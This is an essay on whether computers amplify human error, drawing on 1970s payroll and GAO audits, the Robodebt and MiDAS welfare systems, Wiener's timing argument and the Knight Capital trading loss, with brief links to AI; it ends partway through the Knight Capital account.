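# Do Computers Amplify Human Error? A 1970s Argument and Its Bearing on AI

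## The saying and the computing of its time

"To err is human; to really foul things up requires a computer" is an American joke of the late 1960s that spread widely over the following decade. Auditors, engineers and critics of computing seriously held the idea behind it, that a small human mistake can do more harm when a machine carries it out than when a clerk does. People now say much the same of artificial intelligence. David A. Reiser, an American lawyer included in This Day in Quotes' collection of variants, *To err is human*, titled a post "To err is human, but Artificial Intelligence will make human errors worse". He feared that language models that draft criminal appeals would aggravate flaws already common in judicial decisions.

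The joke as it stands is too short to be true or false, because it combines several ways a machine might enlarge a mistake. Evidence for one is often not evidence for another. Distinguishing them requires some knowledge of the machines its first readers had in mind.

### Origin and spread

The first half of the line is a Latin proverb, *errare humanum est*. Alexander Pope added "to forgive, divine" in *An Essay on Criticism* in 1711, and humorists have been replacing his ending ever since. The earliest documented use of the computer ending is in Bill Vaughan's newspaper column "Senator Soaper" in April 1969, according to This Day in Quotes, which credits Quote Investigator with the finding. Agatha Christie published a similar line the same year in her detective novel *Hallowe'en Party*, where a character remarks that human error is nothing to what a computer can do if it tries. Since the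 two writers made the joke on different continents within months of each other, it may well have been circulating already.

The saying therefore predates the 1970s, the decade people usually associate with it, but it became popular then. The *Farmers' Almanac* carried the line in 1978, shops had it on a plaque by 1980, and a scientific journal ran an editorial titled *To err is human, it takes a computer to really foul things* (1985). People also came to attribute the line to the biologist Paul Ehrlich, but This Day in Quotes searched his books, speeches and interviews and did not find it.

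The date matters because few of Vaughan's readers in 1969 would have touched a computer. They knew it as a machine in somebody else's building that produced their bills.

### From form to cheque

In such a building, a clerk first filled in a form or a time sheet, and a keypunch operator then copied it onto a punched card, using a keyboard much like a typewriter's. The usual card had 80 columns, each holding one letter or digit as a pattern of holes. IBM's *Data Processing Systems Basic Concepts* (1973), a course for the company's staff, uses a payroll card with the employee's name in columns 1 to 16, the social security number in columns 18 to 26 and the department in columns 27 and 28. Printed headings helped people read the card, but the machine used only the positions of the holes, so a card without headings gave the same result. If the operator punched a number in the wrong columns, the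 machine treated it as a different fact about the employee.

Offices kept their long-term records in a master file, typically on a reel of magnetic tape, with one record for each employee or customer. The program identified each record by a key, such as a clock number. A second file, the transaction file, held the changes. Tape is read in order, so a program could reach a record only by reading all those before it. Offices therefore saved up changes, sorted them by key and ran them together, often overnight, a practice called batch processing. The program read the old master file and the transactions side by side and wrote a new master file, updating the records that had changes, dropping those marked for deletion and copying the rest unchanged.

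Because of this copying, a wrong entry in the master file passed into each new version until somebody sent in a transaction to change it. Nobody was likely to find it by chance either. IBM told its trainees that a person can work out what a card contains by looking at the holes, but that the magnetic spots on a tape are invisible.

The computer used the master file to print the documents that the outside world saw. IBM described a payroll system for its 1130, a small computer of the period, that took in source documents from six plants. The system used one set of records to produce cheques and stubs, a cheque register, a payroll register, lists of deductions for union dues, credit union and stock, and the employer's quarterly tax report. An IBM introduction to punched-card accounting calls this the basic principle of the method: an office records a fact once, and every later machine run draws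 on that record. IBM's *Data Entry Marketing Guide* (1969) called telephone and utility bills "turn around" documents, meaning that the computer produced them and the office later used the returned ones to update the master file.

Van Ness (1962), in *Principles of Punched Card Data Processing*, gave accuracy and control as one reason for mechanising, along with economy and the volume of data. He described the older method as a clerk multiplying hours by hourly rate for one employee after another, and he thought an office could divide such work among only so many people before delays and errors became excessive. That clerk is the right standard of comparison when asking whether computers make mistakes worse.

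### One wrong code

Suppose a firm promotes a storeman to pay grade 12, which pays $4.10 an hour. (The figures are invented, but the procedure follows the IBM course and the 1130 payroll.) A typist in the personnel office types 21 on the form instead. Grade 21 is for foremen, who earn $7.60 an hour.

The form goes to the keypunch room, where an operator punches the form's 21 into a card. A second operator types the same data on a verifier, a machine that compares her keystrokes with the holes and stops at any difference. There is no difference, because both operators read the same form. In the 1130 system that IBM described, an editing program then read the cards and produced control totals, which staff could compare with sums taken from the paper. These also agree, because the cards match the form. A check that the grade exists would also pass. That night's run finds the storeman's record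 by his clock number and writes 21 into it.

On Friday the payroll program multiplies 40 hours by $7.60 and prints a cheque for $304, when the worker should have received $164. Every part of the machinery has worked, and the program will make the same overpayment next Friday.

An *error* is a wrong human act or decision, in this case the typist's swapping of two digits. A *fault* is the resulting defect in a program, its data or its settings, here the 21 in the master file. A *failure* is a wrong result or action that the fault produces when the system runs, here each cheque for $304. *Amplification* is the extra harm an error does because a machine, rather than a person, carries out the work.

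The last definition contains a comparison, and the comparison can be put into figures. If each wrong act does harm *h* and there are *n* of them before someone corrects the fault, the total harm is *n* × *h*. Amplification is the machine's total less the person's:

*h* × (*n* with the machine − *n* with the person)

Each bad cheque costs the firm $140, so if ten go out before anyone notices, the loss is $1,400. A wages clerk who misread the grade one Friday and read it correctly the next would have lost $140, so the amplification is $1,260. But a clerk can also copy a wrong grade into her wage book and work from it every week. If she knows the storeman and becomes suspicious at the second payday, her error costs $280 and the amplification falls to $1,120. If she never questions the entry, there may be no amplification. Much of the argument about computers and error depends on which clerk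 the computer is compared with, and people who tell horror stories about computers rarely mention one.

A firm that put a check digit on its pay grades would have caught the slip and lost nothing. *Business Systems With Punched Card Data Processing and System 3 Model 10* (1973), a textbook, describes this method, the self-checking number, in which an extra digit lets the machine test the number by arithmetic. A common version, modulus 11, multiplies each digit by a weight that rises from right to left and sets the final digit so that the results add up to a multiple of 11. Grade 12 becomes 124, because (1 × 3) + (2 × 2) + (4 × 1) = 11. If the first two digits are swapped, the sum is (2 × 3) + (1 × 2) + (4 × 1) = 12, and the machine rejects the card.

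A program can also contain a fault that causes no failure for a long time, until particular data triggers it. IBM gives its trainees a small example, a program that reads sales records, sorted by office and then by salesman, and prints a total for each salesman. The programmer has made it check for a change of salesman before it checks for a change of office. This is harmless as long as the salesman's number changes whenever the office does. In IBM's data, however, salesman 6 of office 2, with sales of $4, comes directly before a different salesman 6, of office 4, with sales of $3. The program treats them as one man and credits the first with $7. The input is correct, and so is the grand total of $27, because each sale is still counted once. An auditor who compared only the grand total with the paper records would therefore miss the error.

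### "Garbage in, garbage out"

Computing already had a proverb about mistakes when Vaughan made his joke. Word Histories' *'garbage in, garbage out'* (2022) traces it to an article in the *Hammond Times*, an Indiana newspaper, on 10 November 1957. The article describes the mathematicians who ran the US Army's computers. One of them, Specialist William D. Mellin, explains that the machine will repeat a programmer's mistakes because "it can't think for itself". He was talking about sloppy programs. The later standard meaning, in which the garbage is bad data, is narrower.

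No one knows who coined the phrase. George Fuechsel, who taught IBM's customers to use its 305 RAMAC computer, believed he had coined it in 1958 or 1959, and several books credit him. Atlas Obscura's *Is This the First Time Anyone Printed, ‘Garbage In, Garbage Out’?* points out that the Hammond article is earlier, and that Mellin did not claim to have coined it. The idea is much older. Charles Babbage, who designed mechanical calculators in the nineteenth century, recalled that people had twice asked him whether his machine would give the right answers if given the wrong figures. He could not understand the confusion of ideas behind the question.

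This proverb and Vaughan's joke are different claims. "Garbage in, garbage out" means that a bad input or a bad program gives a bad output. That applies just as well to a clerk with a pencil, and it doesn't cover how much harm follows. Amplification is about the amount of harm, compared with what the clerk would cause. Either can hold without the other. An engineer who feeds one wrong measurement into a calculation, gets an absurd answer and throws it away has had garbage in and garbage out with no amplification. Conversely, IBM's sales program would go on misattributing sales month after month from good input.

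A few early users extended "garbage in, garbage out" to suggest amplification. In February 1964 a science writer at the *Cincinnati Enquirer* reported a longer form, GIGOAMS, for "Garbage In—Garbage Out—At Machine Speed", though he applied it to badly framed questions put to a computer. That April, Charles Hettinger of the National Instructional Television Library borrowed the phrase for television, warning that a poor programme is available at once on any number of sets. Word Histories records both uses. Hettinger expressed the idea behind the joke more clearly, five years before the joke appeared.

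Critics also objected to the proverb's use as an excuse. In July 1961 Vice-Admiral John T. Hayward, a deputy chief of naval operations, put the responsibility on people: "The system is only as good as the men who operate it." *GIGO (1961)*, a post to a linguists' mailing list, quotes his remark and a letter that W. E. Patton sent to the *Los Angeles Times* that December. Patton wrote that data processing people had coined the phrase "to defend their position", when a proper system ought to include controls on its input as well as its output. In the case of the storeman's cheque, Hayward would presumably hold the typist responsible, while Patton would hold responsible whoever designed a pay system in which two swapped digits could pass every check.

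### Six claims in one joke

The claim that computers "really foul things up" might mean at least six things, and the payroll office has an example of each.

The plainest way a computer amplifies error is by repetition, because it applies the same fault to every case the fault covers. If the typist's slip is in the table of hourly rates instead of one man's record, everybody in grade 12 gets the wrong pay on the same day, whereas a roomful of clerks would make scattered mistakes. The General Accounting Office, which examined federal agencies for Congress, raised this concern in its 1976 audit, *Improvements Needed in Managing Automated Decisionmaking by Computers Throughout the Federal Government*. Speed is a separate matter, although people often mention the two together. A weekly payroll repeats its faults but leaves six days between runs to find them. The claim about speed is that some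 machines leave no such interval, so wrong actions pile up faster than anyone can notice and stop them.

Two of the claims concern the people around the machine. The first is that they trust it too much. The wages office passes the cheque for $304 because the computer worked it out, though someone would have questioned the same figure in a clerk's handwriting. *GIGO*, an entry in a glossary of programmers' slang, records a sardonic later reading of the initials, "Garbage In, Gospel Out". Rosenberg (1980), in *Incomprehensible Computer Systems*, a master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued that the incomprehensibility of large systems is strongly linked to the need to trust them. This suggests that trust is less a lapse of attention than a condition of using such systems. The second claim is that people lose skills. After some years of printed payrolls, nobody in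 the office has worked out a wage by hand, has a feel for what a storeman earns, or could take over if the computer stopped.

Errors also spread between systems. The storeman's wrong pay enters the firm's tax report, so whoever receives the report has the wrong figure in their own files, and correcting the payroll will not correct it there. Finally, nobody takes responsibility for the error. The typist, the two operators and the programmer have each done a small part of the job, the storeman is told that it was the computer, and no one person has both the duty and the power to fix his record. A training slide attributed to IBM and dated 1979 concluded that because nobody can hold a computer accountable, it should make no management decisions.

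These claims concern different parts of *n* × *h*. Repetition and spread increase the number of wrong acts that one fault produces. Speed increases how many occur before the fault is corrected, while trust, lost skill and missing responsibility delay the correction. A case can therefore confirm one claim without confirming the others. For example, a billing system may send the same wrong demand to thousands of customers, none of whom believes it.

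The joke may be evidence of none of this and may simply record people's annoyance with a new technology. Much supports this reading. In 1961, Patton expected people to keep ridiculing computers until the industry had better systems engineers. The March–April 1980 cover of the magazine Computers and People advertised "The Frustrating World of Computers" and "The $11,940 Check: A Comedy of Errors". The form of the joke also fits anything people like to grumble about. This Day in Quotes has a version in which it takes the Berkeley City Council to really screw up, and nobody would infer from it that city councils amplify error.

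The saying's popularity proves very little about whether computers amplified errors. People were probably more likely to talk about an absurd bill from a machine than a slightly wrong one from a clerk. But their annoyance may still have had a real cause, and the same magazine cover also listed a sober article on the automatic prevention of computer errors. Comparing the harm done by errors in computerised and clerical offices could help distinguish these explanations. If the joke only expressed annoyance, a typical error should have done no more harm in a computerised office than in a clerical one. If computers amplified errors, the harm per error should have been larger. This could be true even if the computer had made errors much rarer.

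## One mistake repeated in every case

By the mid-1970s the US government was paying pensioners, veterans and contractors by computer, and many of the payments went out without anyone checking them. The General Accounting Office (GAO) investigated how often this went wrong and published its findings in April 1976. Its audit is useful for examining the claim about repetition, the simplest of those behind the joke, and the GAO was candid about how little anyone knew.

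### The audit of 1976

The systems that GAO wanted to study had no established name, so it called them "automated decisionmaking applications". It meant programs that start actions by applying criteria set by managers, where many of the actions take effect without human review. In its stock control example, a customer's order takes the stock of an item below the reorder level, and the computer issues a purchase order. If managers have set it to hold back purchases over $5,000, somebody reviews those, and smaller orders go straight to the supplier. The definition left out most mathematical models, as well as programs that only make recommendations, provided staff review all of them. It depended on whether a person reviewed the output before action was taken, regardless of how sophisticated the program was.

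No central list of such programs existed. GAO sent a questionnaire to 15 agencies that used computers heavily, and almost all of them responded with examples, supplying 128 between them. Nobody reviewed any of the output from 35 of these programs, and staff reviewed no more than a tenth of the output from another 42. Together the programs issued more than 1.7 billion unreviewed actions a year. These included $26 billion in payments (excluding payroll), $10 billion in bills, and orders to buy, ship, repair or scrap $8 billion worth of material. The true totals were higher, because some agencies sent only typical examples and many could not say how much a program handled.

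GAO collected 32 reports in which the internal auditors of seven agencies had described wrong decisions by such programs. It did not check the actions itself. The auditors found incomplete, mistaken or obsolete decision criteria 30 times, programming errors 10 times, and problems that could have been either 14 times. They also found incorrect data 30 times and missing data 16 times.

Only 13 of the 32 reports estimated the damage, and those estimates came to tens of millions of dollars a year. In its concluding chapter, GAO wrote of hundreds of millions, but it showed no calculation for the increase and conceded elsewhere in the audit that there was no basis for estimating the total. GAO's *Automated Decisionmaking and Computer-Related Crimes* (1977) repeated the larger figure without qualification. EDP Analyzer (1977), a periodical for data-processing managers, pointed out that the cases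 could only be ones that somebody had detected, and questioned whether federal agencies were typical of other organisations.

GAO had no figures for clerks' mistakes, which is a more serious gap for anyone asking whether computers make mistakes worse. GAO's *Assuring Accurate and Legal Payments* describes clerks who prepared each voucher and compared it with the source documents, under officers who examined the documents before paying. GAO's *New Methods Needed for Checking Payments Made by Computers* (1977) found that the officers responsible for computer payments often could not examine those documents at all. A check had disappeared, but nobody had measured how many mistakes it used to catch. GAO believed that most of the computers' decisions were correct. The Defense Department, replying to a draft of the 1976 audit, claimed that its special controls gave managers more control over automated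 systems than over manual ones, but it had no figures either. GAO also concentrated on the government's money. A 1979 consumer survey examined the trouble that wrong bills caused the people who received them.

### Three cases

The Veterans Administration (VA) paid a monthly allowance to more than 185,000 veterans who were learning a trade on the job. The allowance fell every six months, on the assumption that a veteran's wage would rise as he learned. When a clerk changed an award, for instance because the veteran's dependants had changed, the clerk filled in a supplemental form and was supposed to enter code 77 as the reason. The code made the program schedule the reductions. If the clerk left it out, the computer paid the highest rate for the whole training period. The VA's auditors tested 121 of these forms and found that 22, from ten offices, lacked the code. They estimated the potential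 overpayments at $700,000.

The clerks' omissions were scattered slips, and the VA suggested that new staff and fatigue might explain them. The program's designer made the more consequential error by forgetting a check that would reject any form with this entry incomplete. Such a check would have sent all 22 forms back. Without it, one omission could affect every later monthly cheque to that veteran. Still, the $700,000 was only about 0.3 per cent of the $225 million that the program paid out in a year.

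One Army agency processed at least 250,000 requisitions a year by computer, and about 65 per cent of them went through without review. Some of its stock contained radioactive material. Managers were supposed to give each radioactive item code 8, which stopped the computer from issuing it automatically, so that they could confirm that the customer was authorised to have it and knew the necessary safeguards. Army auditors checked 86 radioactive items and found 29 with the wrong code. Eighteen of those were coded 0, which meant "no special handling". Most of the miscoded items had been in the supply system for 4 to 13 years. In one year the computer filled at least 38 requisitions for the 18 items coded 0 and released 423 units to Army customers and foreign governments.

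The program used an item's code to decide what to show the manager, so a wrong code both misdescribed the item and prevented the review in which someone might have noticed the mistake. A safeguard that relies on the same data as the decision will fail when that data is wrong. The fault produced dozens of wrong actions but, as far as anyone could tell, no injury. A health physicist later studied the items and concluded that the customers who had received them could use them safely.

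In the Navy, the individual mistakes were tiny. Its Aviation Supply Office used a computer file of past demand to decide how many spare parts to buy. When a unit cancelled an order for a part it no longer needed, the demand stayed in the file. GAO's *Better Methods Needed for Canceling Orders for Materiel No Longer Required*, published in May 1974, describes a Marine air wing that ordered ten safety lock pins and later cancelled them. About eight months after the original order, the supply office bought 240 pins for $8,244. Without the ten cancelled pins in the file, it would have bought 236, for about $138 less.

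GAO used a series of estimates to get from the four lock pins to a cost for the whole Navy. In one quarterly check, the Navy had identified $65 million of orders as no longer needed. About 80 per cent of Navy demand was recurring, which left $52 million. In GAO's tests, about 66 per cent of the recurring orders had become invalid because the unit's authorised stock had since fallen, making the old demand a bad guide to future demand. That left $34 million. The Navy spent about 30 cents on purchases and repairs for every dollar of recurring demand, so GAO estimated the waste at roughly $10 million.

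The 66 per cent matters because it met an objection from the Navy. In January 1969 the Navy's auditors had estimated that the office's past demand was overstated by $160 million a year. The Navy command thought this too high, because a unit may cancel an order after repairing the broken part or taking one from other equipment, in which case the need was real and will probably recur. The $10 million is probably too low. GAO derived it in 1974 from a single quarterly check, but in 1976 described it as the cost per year. If other quarters were similar, as GAO believed, the annual waste may have been several times greater.

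### What delay costs

One chapter of the 1976 audit argues that these programs go on making bad decisions until someone corrects them, so that an insignificant error in one action grows large over thousands or millions. The argument amounts to a formula:

*loss = cost per wrong action × wrong actions per day × days to correction*

The last two terms together give *n*, the number of wrong acts. GAO remarked that an error left for five years costs more than one corrected after three months. At the Navy figure of $10 million a year, three months of the fault would cost $2.5 million and five years would cost $50 million. These totals are arithmetic, not GAO findings, and assume that the waste continued at an even rate.

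By the same formula, small purchases that nobody would question can add up to a large loss. If every wrong purchase had cost the Navy only $138, as the lock pins did, about 200 a day would have wasted $10 million in a year. With enough wrong actions per minute, even a short delay can lead to a ruinous loss, as it did for the trading company Knight Capital in one morning in 2012.

Days to correction include both the time taken to find a fault and the time taken to remove it. The Navy was very slow to remove its fault. The command agreed in 1969 that the file needed correcting, but said other work would prevent this before 1971. When GAO looked in 1972, nothing had changed. The Navy set up a high-priority project only on 14 June 1974, after GAO had reported and the Defense Department had intervened. Officials attributed the delay partly to internal disagreement about which cancellations should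 reduce the recorded demand, and partly to more urgent programming. They also admitted that the offices managing the stock had not pressed for a change, because lower demand could mean a lower budget. The five years are therefore counted from the discovery of the fault, and GAO did not say how long it had existed before that.

When the Navy finally acted, the computer applied the correction as reliably as it had repeated the mistake. If clerks had been making the same mistake, the Navy would have had to retrain every one of them, and some would have forgotten. GAO's *Procedures and Practices Used by Army and Navy Inventory Managers* (1977) credited a new automatic system with saving an estimated $44 million between July 1974 and March 1976 by cancelling orders that units no longer needed. That figure covers more than the old demand file, so it cannot confirm the $10 million estimate.

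### Finding the fault sooner

GAO's remedies aimed to keep faults out of the programs and to correct sooner any that got in. GAO had asked members of three professional associations to rate possible solutions, and 263 people replied.

The cheapest remedy was the input check, or "edit check", which rejects a form with a missing or impossible entry. It would have solved the VA's problem but not the Army's, because 0 is a valid code for an item that isn't radioactive. Checks also take staff time, and one agency was trying to limit them so that its computer would reject fewer documents.

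GAO also wanted people independent of both the designers and the users to review each program before it went into operation and again shortly afterwards. The Air Force Audit Agency already did this for selected systems, and it found the same kinds of faults that other auditors were finding in programs already in use. It never calculated the savings, since the programmers often made corrections on the spot. Even the VA's small program for supplemental education awards had more than 1,100 lines of code and about 420 decision points for reviewers to check. The Navy's repair program had more than 64,800 lines. Agency officials agreed that testing for every condition was virtually impossible.

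Some faults would therefore survive, and GAO recommended that agencies keep examining what the programs did in operation. The Social Security Administration took continuous random samples of output, and its officials said that these had exposed mistakes in design, programming and data. It kept no count of the mistakes or their cost, so the only evidence of the method's value is the officials' word. The VA reviewed education payments above a certain amount. When GAO asked agencies why staff reviewed some of a program's output, the most common reason was that the payment exceeded a money limit of this kind.

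Looking hardest at the largest payments is sensible for isolated mistakes, but a repeated mistake can do its damage entirely below the review limit. GAO thought the VA's method had limited value because some types of transaction would never be reviewed. In another of GAO's examples, cancelled orders in the demand file at Fort Sill, an Army post in Oklahoma, led the computer to set a stock target of 199 vehicle repair kits instead of 151. The whole target was worth $609 and the excess $147. Under the $5,000 limit in GAO's stock-control example, nobody would have looked at such an order, or at 10,000 more like it, which would have wasted almost $1.5 million. The lock-pin order, at $8,244, would have reached a reviewer, but it was for 240 pins when 236 were right, so he would have had no reason to stop it.

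A random sample is as likely to include a small payment as a large one, and a fault that is repeated often is easier to find in it. If the forms the VA's auditors examined were typical, about 18 per cent of all forms lacked the code. A random sample of only 20 forms would then have had a 98 per cent chance of including at least one bad one, because the chance of missing them all is 0.82 to the power of 20, or about 2 per cent. For a 95 per cent chance of finding a fault that affects one case in a thousand, the sample would need about 3,000 cases. The money limit is therefore still useful to an office that also worries about rare, expensive mistakes.

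The Navy kept its limits for years. In 1985 GAO listed high dollar thresholds for review among the reasons Navy stock offices were failing to cancel orders they did not need. The Aviation Supply Office eventually lowered its threshold to $25, and GAO reported that the Navy's other stock office reduced its own to zero.

Checking more cases helps only if the checker can recognise a wrong one. A checker who applies the same rule as the program will approve whatever the rule produces. GAO said little in its audit about this problem, which became central in two welfare systems about forty years later.

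### Robodebt

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme in which Australia's Department of Human Services tried to recover overpaid welfare benefits. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an Australian regulator's summary of the official inquiry, explains that the scheme relied heavily on "income averaging". This method took a person's income for a longer period, typically a tax year, and assumed that they had earned it evenly. Peter Whiteford, who examined the method for the inquiry, wrote in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that many people without standard full-time jobs are unlikely to earn so steadily. The method was especially likely to misjudge students' earnings, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

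Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then stops work and claims benefits for the other half of the year. Her income for the year is A$13,000, an average of A$500 a fortnight. She truthfully reports no earnings while on benefits, but the calculation counts A$500 as earnings in each of those fortnights, so she appears to have concealed income and to owe money.

The scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. A parliamentary report, *Accountability and justice*, estimated that it raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, or about A$4,000 each. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors. Counts of victims vary, and the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission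 into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number at more than 500,000.

The scheme began with a limited release. By the weeks before Christmas 2016 it was sending out more than 20,000 notices a week, according to the Law Society Journal, and was already under heavy public criticism. Tribunals rejected the use of averaging in many individual cases, but Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the scheme stayed in place. The government did not announce until November 2019 that it would stop raising debts on averaging alone. If it had raised them at an even pace throughout, about A$1.1 billion of the A$1.73 billion would have come after the end of 2016. This estimate is rough because the pace changed, but it suggests that most of the damage came after public warning of the fault.

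The government could cancel a debt and refund the money, but it could not undo what *Accountability and justice* called devastating emotional and psychological harm, so a formula that measures loss in dollars leaves out much of what the scheme did. The scheme also fell short financially. *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* described the projected savings as unreal and added up further costs, including administration, a class action settlement and the inquiry itself.

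### MiDAS

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) opened to people claiming unemployment benefit in October 2013. It compared their records with information from employers and other agencies to look for signs of fraud. In *Cahoo v. SAS Inst*, an early ruling in a lawsuit by claimants, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan said the system also used a kind of averaging, which spread a person's income over a quarter across every week. The court was then assuming that the claimants' allegations were true, so its description is not a finding.

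If the system flagged a claim, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. The decision then followed a "logic tree", a fixed series of questions in which each answer determines the next step. According to the federal appeal judgment, the Sixth Circuit's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*, certain multiple-choice answers led to a finding of fraud, and so did failing to return the form. But fraud requires intent, as the District Court's *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* points out, and people fail to return forms for many reasons. A claimant who did not protest within 30 days could later lose new benefits, a tax refund or part of their wages. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reported fines of tens of thousands of dollars against innocent people.

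The state turned off automatic fraud decisions in August 2015, after 22 months. By then the system had flagged 53,633 cases. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) reports that the state's first review found no fraud in 20,965 of 22,427 cases, or 93 per cent. If the system flagged cases at an even rate, a correction after three months would have limited the total to about 7,300.

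The 93 per cent probably overstates the failure rate of the whole system, though people often quote it as that rate. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) announced a review of about 28,000 further cases, of which the agency was reversing about 47.5 per cent. If that share held for all of them, the state wrongly accused around 34,000 people, about two-thirds of the cases in the two reviews combined. The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) gives a higher total of about 40,000. The Associated Press (2017) attributed the 93 per cent to cases that the computer itself had decided. Staff may have been more involved in the others, which would help explain the lower rate in the second review.

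Turning off the automatic decisions did not restore what people had lost, and the Ford School reports that they waited nearly nine years for a $20 million settlement. The Sixth Circuit ruled in favour of two supervisors because the four remaining plaintiffs had received some notice and a chance to appeal before they lost anything, and no earlier case had clearly established that this was inadequate. The judges did not decide whether the questionnaires and notices were constitutional. The problem extends beyond Michigan and Australia. Gilman (2026), in the law journal article *Code and Consequences*, writes that government agencies around the world have wrongly accused thousands of people with the help of fraud-detection algorithms.

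### A slip or a policy

A computer will repeat a coding slip or a bad policy in every case, but the two need different remedies. A coding slip makes the program do something its owner did not intend; the VA, for example, never wanted to pay trainees the top rate throughout. A programmer can find the slip by comparing the program with its specification, and the owner will usually be glad to have it fixed. A program that carries out a bad policy does what its owner intended and matches its specification. To find the fault, someone has to compare the result with the law or with the facts of a person's life, and then persuade the owner to give up the policy.

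Robodebt was a bad policy that could produce false debts without any programmer making a mistake. In its preface, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the Royal Commission called averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology". MiDAS combined a slip with a bad policy. Records described in Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* point to a major glitch in importing data, a slip that meant the system often accused people without having all the information it needed. The rule that treated an unanswered questionnaire as fraud was a policy, and it would have been unfair even with perfect data.

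An oversight can also become a decision over time. The Navy's demand file may have begun as an oversight, but after January 1969 the Navy knew about it and chose to leave it alone. Failures of judgement seem to have been common in the 1970s too, since GAO's auditors found poor criteria three times as often as programming errors. But the category included criteria that were incomplete or out of date, which perhaps nobody would have wanted to defend.

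One could object that a bad policy tells us nothing about computers, because clerks with the same instructions would reach the same wrong decisions. Evidence from Michigan supports this. In a later ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan accepted that the computer might not have handled every stage of the plaintiffs' cases. This made little difference, because the agency's logic trees "mandated a finding of fraud" whenever a claimant failed to respond. On this view, Robodebt was the fault of the policy rather than the computer.

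The objection is right about each individual decision, but amplification depends on the number of decisions. If an officer had needed to examine every case, the department probably could not have sent 20,000 notices a week without far more staff. Many officers would presumably have applied the average as instructed, but one with the student's file open might have asked her which months she had worked, which the program had no opportunity to do.

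## Mistakes that outrun correction

The Navy's auditors found the fault in its demand file five years before anyone seriously tried to remove it. Robodebt continued for almost three years after heavy public criticism began. In both cases people had time to act sooner but did not. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worried about the opposite case, in which people would be willing to stop a machine but would learn too late that they needed to.

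### Wiener's timing argument

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, was answering a comforting belief. Many people supposed that nothing can come out of a machine that nobody has put into it, and that people can therefore interfere with it whenever they like. Wiener rejected this. His argument from timing has four steps:

1. Over a limited range of operations, machines act far faster than people.
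2. People may need longer to understand what a machine is doing than the machine needs to do it.
3. Criticism prevents harm only if it arrives while there is still something to prevent.
4. A machine that is open to human criticism in principle may therefore be beyond it in practice.

Wiener allowed that people can perhaps eventually understand any machine they build, but they might do so only long after it has finished its task. He compared this to a car that may hit a wall before the driver can react. The comparison is a little misleading, because the driver understands the car and is only slow to brake, whereas Wiener was more concerned about slow understanding. He expected learning machines to make this problem worse. Programs that learned to play checkers (draughts) could already beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play. But the argument also applies to a machine that follows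 a fixed rule, as long as it works faster than anyone can check the results.

Wiener argued that an off switch is no use to someone who doesn't know when to press it, in reply to the objection that people can always switch the machine off. He compared this person to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles may be healthy but who cannot stand up because he cannot feel the position of his limbs. Someone may also know that a machine must be stopped but not know how to stop it. In the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, the boy knows that the enchanted broom is about to drown him, but he would have to search his master's books for the spell that stops it.

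To stop a machine in time, then, people need a sign that something is wrong, a way to stop the machine, and enough time to act. They don't always need to know the cause. A factory worker who sees smoke can cut the power without knowing what is burning. Wiener did not distinguish between understanding a machine and knowing that it needs to be stopped, but the difference mattered at Knight Capital.

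He added that the action must be irrevocable as well as fast, a condition people often leave out. If a computer sends a wrong bill in a millisecond and the firm cancels it the next day, the speed has done little harm.

Speed is also different from repetition. The car hits the wall only once, while the Navy's demand file was a slow system that repeated its mistake for years. One of Wiener's own examples blurs the two. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped production. This factory resembles the demand file, since it wasn't too fast for its owner, who could have counted the unsold bottles at any time.

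A mistake therefore outruns correction when people take longer to find and correct it than the machine takes to do harm that its owner cannot bear or undo.

### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a New Jersey broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, made unwanted trades for 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million on them. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the US Securities and Exchange Commission's settlement order, explains how this happened. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

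Knight used a program called SMARS to send customers' orders to the exchanges. SMARS took in a "parent" order and sent out one or more "child" orders to fill it, depending on what shares were available. An old function, Power Peg, had a counter that stopped the child orders once the parent was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of SMARS and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. The move left Power Peg with nothing to stop it from sending child orders if it was ever started again.

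In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange scheme for small investors' orders, due to begin on 1 August. The code was meant to replace the old Power Peg function, and it reused Power Peg's flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order. A "yes" would start the new function on servers with the new code but would still start Power Peg on any server with the old code. Staff installed the new code on a few servers at a time from 27 July, and a technician missed one of the eight. Nobody checked his work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

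At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, Knight's system began sending staff automatic e-mails that mentioned SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alarms, and staff generally did not read them.

When trading began, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth kept sending child orders no matter how many shares it had already traded. From 212 small customer orders, SMARS made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up holding about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold about $3.15 billion of others in error.

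Senior staff saw large positions building up at the opening, but these appeared in an account that held several kinds of positions, so nobody could quickly tell where they came from. The technology team looked for the cause while the system kept trading. At one point the team removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. Orders carrying the flag then started Power Peg on those servers as well.

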